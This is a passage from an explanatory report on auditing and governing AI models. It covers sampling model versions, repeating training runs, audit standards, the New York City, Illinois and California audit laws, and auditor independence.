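A board committee helps only if it learns of problems in time and can act on them. OpenAI already had such a committee in July, with the power to demand reports. The accord would do more if each company published a list of the decisions its committee must approve in advance, such as restarting a training run after a serious incident.

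### One AI chief or several owners

Surveys suggest that most firms have not put one person in charge of AI governance. In McKinsey's *The state of AI* (March 2025), 28% of respondents at organisations that use AI said the chief executive oversaw it, and 17% named the board. On average, respondents counted two leaders in charge. The survey also found that firms where the chief executive oversaw AI governance were more likely to report higher profits from generative AI. However, respondents judged the profits themselves, and the survey did not measure whether such firms had fewer failures.

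IBM's Institute for Business Value reported in 2025 that 26% of the organisations it surveyed had a chief AI officer, up from 11% two years earlier, and that firms with one earned a higher return on their AI spending. IBM sells AI services, and firms that appoint such an officer may already be better at using AI, so the figures are weak evidence that the post causes the higher return.

The case for a single officer is that someone is always accountable. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a global bank whose fraud model worked well but whose staff mishandled its alerts. Some alerts went to the wrong team, and others stayed open because no group was clearly responsible for the next step. Customer service sometimes called clients about alerts that the fraud team had not yet checked. The bank fixed this by going through the process step by step and assigning each decision to a team.

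The same researchers argue that no single department can be accountable for AI, because the risks cut across departments and each one knows something the others do not. A chief AI officer may also have the conflict of interest described above. US federal agencies must each appoint one, and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gives these officers the job of both promoting the use of AI and managing its risks. They can also waive the minimum safeguards for an individual high-impact system if they justify it in writing. An officer whose success depends on how much AI the agency adopts has an incentive to grant these waivers.

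The bank that reassigned its fraud alerts needed one owner for each decision, not a new executive. The system as a whole can still have several owners. The invented bank could appoint a chief AI officer to keep the model register, propose the pass marks and make sure every decision in the table has a named owner. The officer should not be able to approve a failed candidate alone, and the bank should not tie the officer's pay to the number of models in use. The head of validation should report to the head of risk and be able to go directly to the board. In a firm with three models and no risk department, a director from outside the management team could take on the validation role, with a paid expert to read the test results.

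## What auditors can check

The expert who reads a small firm's test results is validating its models, not auditing them. People use "audit" loosely for four kinds of check, so a director who hears that a model has passed an audit should ask which kind it was.

| Check | Who does it | What they judge | What the bank gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent validation | Qualified people who did not build the model | Whether this model is good enough for its use | Approval, or changes to make first |
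| Internal audit | The bank's own auditors, who report to the board | Whether staff, including the validators, follow the bank's rules, and whether the rules work | Findings with deadlines |
| External audit | An outside firm | Whether the bank keeps to a law, a contract or its own published promises | A report, sometimes public |
| Certification | An accredited outside body | Whether the bank's way of managing AI meets a published standard | A certificate, usually for three years |

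Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, internal auditors generally judge whether the validators' work is rigorous rather than repeat it. If validators have approved several hundred versions in a row without requesting a change, an auditor should ask why.

### One refused payment

If a customer complains that the bank refused a payment of 2,001 euros under its old written rule, an auditor can find the line of code, the requirement behind it and the manager who approved it, and can be sure that the bank refused every similar payment. This establishes what the rule was, though such a rule can still be bad, as Robodebt showed.

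Under the trained model, the auditor finds a 180-euro payment that scored 0.31, above the threshold of 0.2. She can load the saved version and confirm the score. She can also change one input at a time, and might find that the score drops to 0.12 if the card has no recent refusals. That would help to answer the customer, but she would learn little about how the model treats other payments, and next month's version may score the same payment differently. The auditor therefore has to examine the process that produced each version, and then test that version on many payments.

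### How many versions to examine

Suppose the bank retrains each of its forty models monthly, releasing 480 versions a year. The auditor should take her list of versions from the log of live decisions, because the register would omit any version that someone released without registering. Any version that appears in the log but not in the register is itself a finding.

She then draws versions at random. If a share *s* of all versions skipped the release gate, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of them is:

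P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With 5% of versions skipping the gate, 25 random versions give 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. Reaching 95% takes 59 versions.

| Share that skipped the gate | Chance of finding one in 25 | Chance of finding one in 59 | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 93% | 99.8% | 29 |

The formula assumes an unlimited number of versions. With only 480, the chances are slightly better. If the auditor is checking a single model with twelve versions a year, they can read all twelve.

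Even if every version an auditor samples went through the gate, other versions may have skipped it. If she samples 25 versions and all of them went through, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 11% of all versions skipped the gate. If she samples 59 and all of them went through, that limit falls to about 5%. Her report should state the limit.

Teams probably skip gates most often in emergency retrainings and in releases just before a bonus date. The auditor should check all of those in addition to the random sample, but count them separately, since only the random sample supports a conclusion about the versions that weren't checked.

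### Tracing a version and repeating a run

For each version in the sample, the auditor compares the training record with the things it describes. She recomputes the fingerprint of the data snapshot, checks that the fraud weight in the settings file is the one the validator approved, and recalculates the June results from the saved scores. She also compares dates and names. An approval dated two days after the first live decision means somebody filled in the form after the version went live, and an access log may show that a builder opened the June payments before the final test.

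Checking the records catches gaps and contradictions, but a consistent record can still be false or incomplete. To test for that, the auditor picks one version and retrains it from the stored snapshot, using the same code, seed and software.

The auditor needs to retrain the model twice, because with only one copy she can't tell small rounding differences from suspicious ones. Suppose her two copies disagree on 30 of June's million payments. If the released model also disagrees with each copy on about 30, the record is probably complete. If it disagrees on 2,000, something happened in October that nobody wrote down, such as a builder deleting a batch of awkward payments by hand.

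A developer of large language models cannot afford to repeat a whole training run for an auditor. But if the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between copies, the auditor can choose one interval at random after the run has finished and repeat only that part of the training.

### Testing behaviour, alerts and hidden routes

Auditors should run the behaviour tests on their own cases and keep those cases from the builders, or the next version may be trained on them. In the algorithmic auditing that Lanzolla and colleagues describe, auditors first identify plausible failures and everyone the system serves or its decisions affect, then examine its outputs, inputs and internal logic. At the bank, an auditor might suspect that the model refuses payments from people who have recently moved to the country, and compare how often it refuses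 genuine payments from new and long-standing customers.

Such a test depends on accurate labels. If the bank recorded blocked payments as fraud whenever cardholders didn't reply, the auditor's figures will repeat any errors in those labels. She can check by phoning a hundred cardholders who never replied and finding out how many were making honest purchases.

The auditor then takes thirty alerts from the past year and looks for a named person, a cause, a decision and a date for each. Nasdaq keeps this kind of audit trail for its market surveillance, according to Lanzolla and colleagues. The auditor should also start from known faults, such as the shop that sent amounts in the wrong currency, and check whether each one set off an alert.

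The last step is the hardest because the auditor is looking for feedback routes missing from the bank's map. The computer system can list every account that read the model's scores in the past quarter, and she needs to visit any department that has an account on that list but isn't on the map.

Auditors can detect some feedback loops in the data. Suppose investigators see payments in red when a fraud model scores them above 0.5. Payments that score 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike, so investigators should confirm fraud about equally often in both. If they confirm 52% of 400 payments just below the line and 66% of 400 just above it, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The red is probably influencing their verdicts, which become labels for the next model.

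### What the standards require

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised its voluntary AI auditing framework in 2024. The framework covers how directors set aims and assign responsibility (governance), how departments find and control risks (management), and the independent assurance that internal auditors give on both. An early task for auditors is to find out where the organisation uses AI. The framework is a good list of subjects, but auditors have to design their own tests, such as repeating a training run.

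ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard against which an organisation can get a certificate. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must:

- assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society
- choose controls for those risks
- audit itself at planned intervals
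- correct the faults it finds

An annex lists 38 controls, including recording where data came from, testing systems before release and monitoring them in use. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds to the general rules for the bodies that issue the certificates. It sets out what their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the length of an audit. Without the knowledge requirements, a certifier that has mostly checked information security could send auditors who have never looked at training data.

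Neither standard sets a pass mark for a model. If the bank gets its certificate in October 2026, it will have released about 36 versions of the fraud model by October 2029, and the certifier will have tested none of them. The certifier normally returns every year and may look at the records of a few. The certificate is evidence that, when the auditors visited, the bank had a working routine for changing its models. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment when something significant changes, but the bank decides whether a monthly retraining is significant. A buyer should also read the certificate's scope, since it may cover only one department or product.

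### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits of this kind. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race or ethnicity, and divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. The employer must publish a summary of the audit.

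For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may have no tool, a tool outside the definition, or a covered tool that it is using illegally, and an outsider cannot tell which.

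Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

The city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law did little to check compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of the period from July 2023 to June 2025 by the state comptroller, who checks how public bodies perform. The department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to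 the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

This is good evidence that the law was poorly enforced. It does not show whether an audit makes a hiring tool fairer, because nobody compared audited tools with similar unaudited ones.

The annual audit cycle is another weakness for tools that learn. In the sample change plan for a hiring tool, the March version had a ratio of 0.94 and the June version had 0.82. A New York employer with no such plan could have the March version audited in April, install the June version, and display 0.94 until the following spring. An audit of the June version would still have found a ratio above 0.8.

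### What an auditor needs to see

Many outside auditors of AI systems have only black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this hides too much. With the model's parameters, auditors can search for harmful behaviour more efficiently and can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. With the training data, code, documents and internal test results, they can find out where a problem came from. The researchers base this on a review of earlier technical work and did not compare audits of the same system by teams with different access.

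For the audit of the bank, the difference is large:

| What the auditor can use | What she can do |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Test behaviour on her own cases |
| The saved model as well | Rescore old decisions, examine how the model works inside |
| Data, code and records as well | Trace versions, repeat a training run |
| Staff and system logs as well | Follow up alerts, look for hidden feedback routes |

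Companies object that such access exposes trade secrets. With the most capable models, it also creates a security risk, because each additional person with access to the parameters makes a leak more likely. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors access through controlled interfaces or in secure rooms on the developer's premises, backed by confidentiality agreements. The auditor can then publish her conclusions without the data. These measures would resolve most of the objection, though a developer could still use secrecy as an excuse for slow or partial access.

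Like an auditor, a bank that buys a model may not have full access to it. The Federal Reserve's guidance recognizes that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still treats validation of the product as important. The bank can at least compare the model's output with later outcomes.

### Illinois requires audits

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build weapons or escaping its developer's control. From 2028, each must also hire an independent auditor every year.

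The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of such models. She must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain every deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of her report with a summary, and must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits test whether companies follow their own standards. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that broke a strict framework once. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left the rating of a model to the company's own judgement, so an auditor would have had little to test on that point. Publishing the frameworks helps a little, because outsiders can compare them.

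The penalties are small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and later ones cost at most $3 million. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit clause, but the final law omitted it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, the NYU centre reports.

### California regulates the auditors

AB 1405, one of California's two laws of 9 September 2026, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on the register may carry out covered audits, which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Neither law requires any company to get an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the conditions auditors must meet. They may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone who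 was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past twelve months. Every report must describe the limits of the audit, and auditors must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" that must prove their expertise to a state agency. Using one can help a company if someone sues it over harm from a model, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court that gives the audit this weight should ask which version of the model the auditor examined.

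Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. The group argued that California was adding to a patchwork of rules by creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by directing the agency to let companies reuse similar audits, which could include work done for ISO/IEC 42001, though someone still has to check what the earlier audit left out.

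Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports new dates of May 2027 for the verifiers' criteria and December 2027 for key work on the register. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures. One is to station verification organisations inside the laboratories of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Others are outside checks of the safety documents that developers file, and a "kill switch" with ongoing outside verification that it works.

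On-site verifiers would suit systems that change constantly. They could see a failed alarm or a skipped review the same week, whereas an annual auditor has to reconstruct a training run from records. But they might grow too friendly with the staff, so the verifying organisation would need to rotate them.

### Cost and the auditor's fee

The cost of an audit depends mainly on the state of the records. If tracing a version takes half a day, 59 versions take about 30 days. If the repeated run, the behaviour tests and the interviews take another 30 days, then at 1,000 euros a day, auditing forty models would cost the bank 60,000 euros a year. That is far less than the 384,000 euros it spends on checking the fraud model alone. When records are missing, the cost rises quickly and the answers get worse, as the Dutch ministry found.

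Even a modest audit may be too expensive for a small firm. The firm can ask its vendor for an audit, which would spread the cost across many customers, but that audit may not cover the firm's own settings or applicants. DLA Piper advises New York employers not to assume that a vendor's audit satisfies the law.

The harder objection is that in both states the company still picks and pays its auditor, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored AB 1405, told CBS News that the industry could not be expected to "simply grade its own homework". Auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient, even if they hold no shares in the client. The final text of AB 1405 is also milder than an earlier version. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the official summaries, shows that the earlier bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after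 an audit. The law as passed bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

The best evidence on how auditors' incentives affect their reports comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally chose and paid its own environmental auditor. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

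The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also easier than repeating an audit of a model, though a second auditor could rerun the same training job or test cases. A state could copy the scheme by charging developers a fee and assigning auditors from its register. Illinois can already charge large developers for the cost of running its law, but it lets each developer hire its own auditor.
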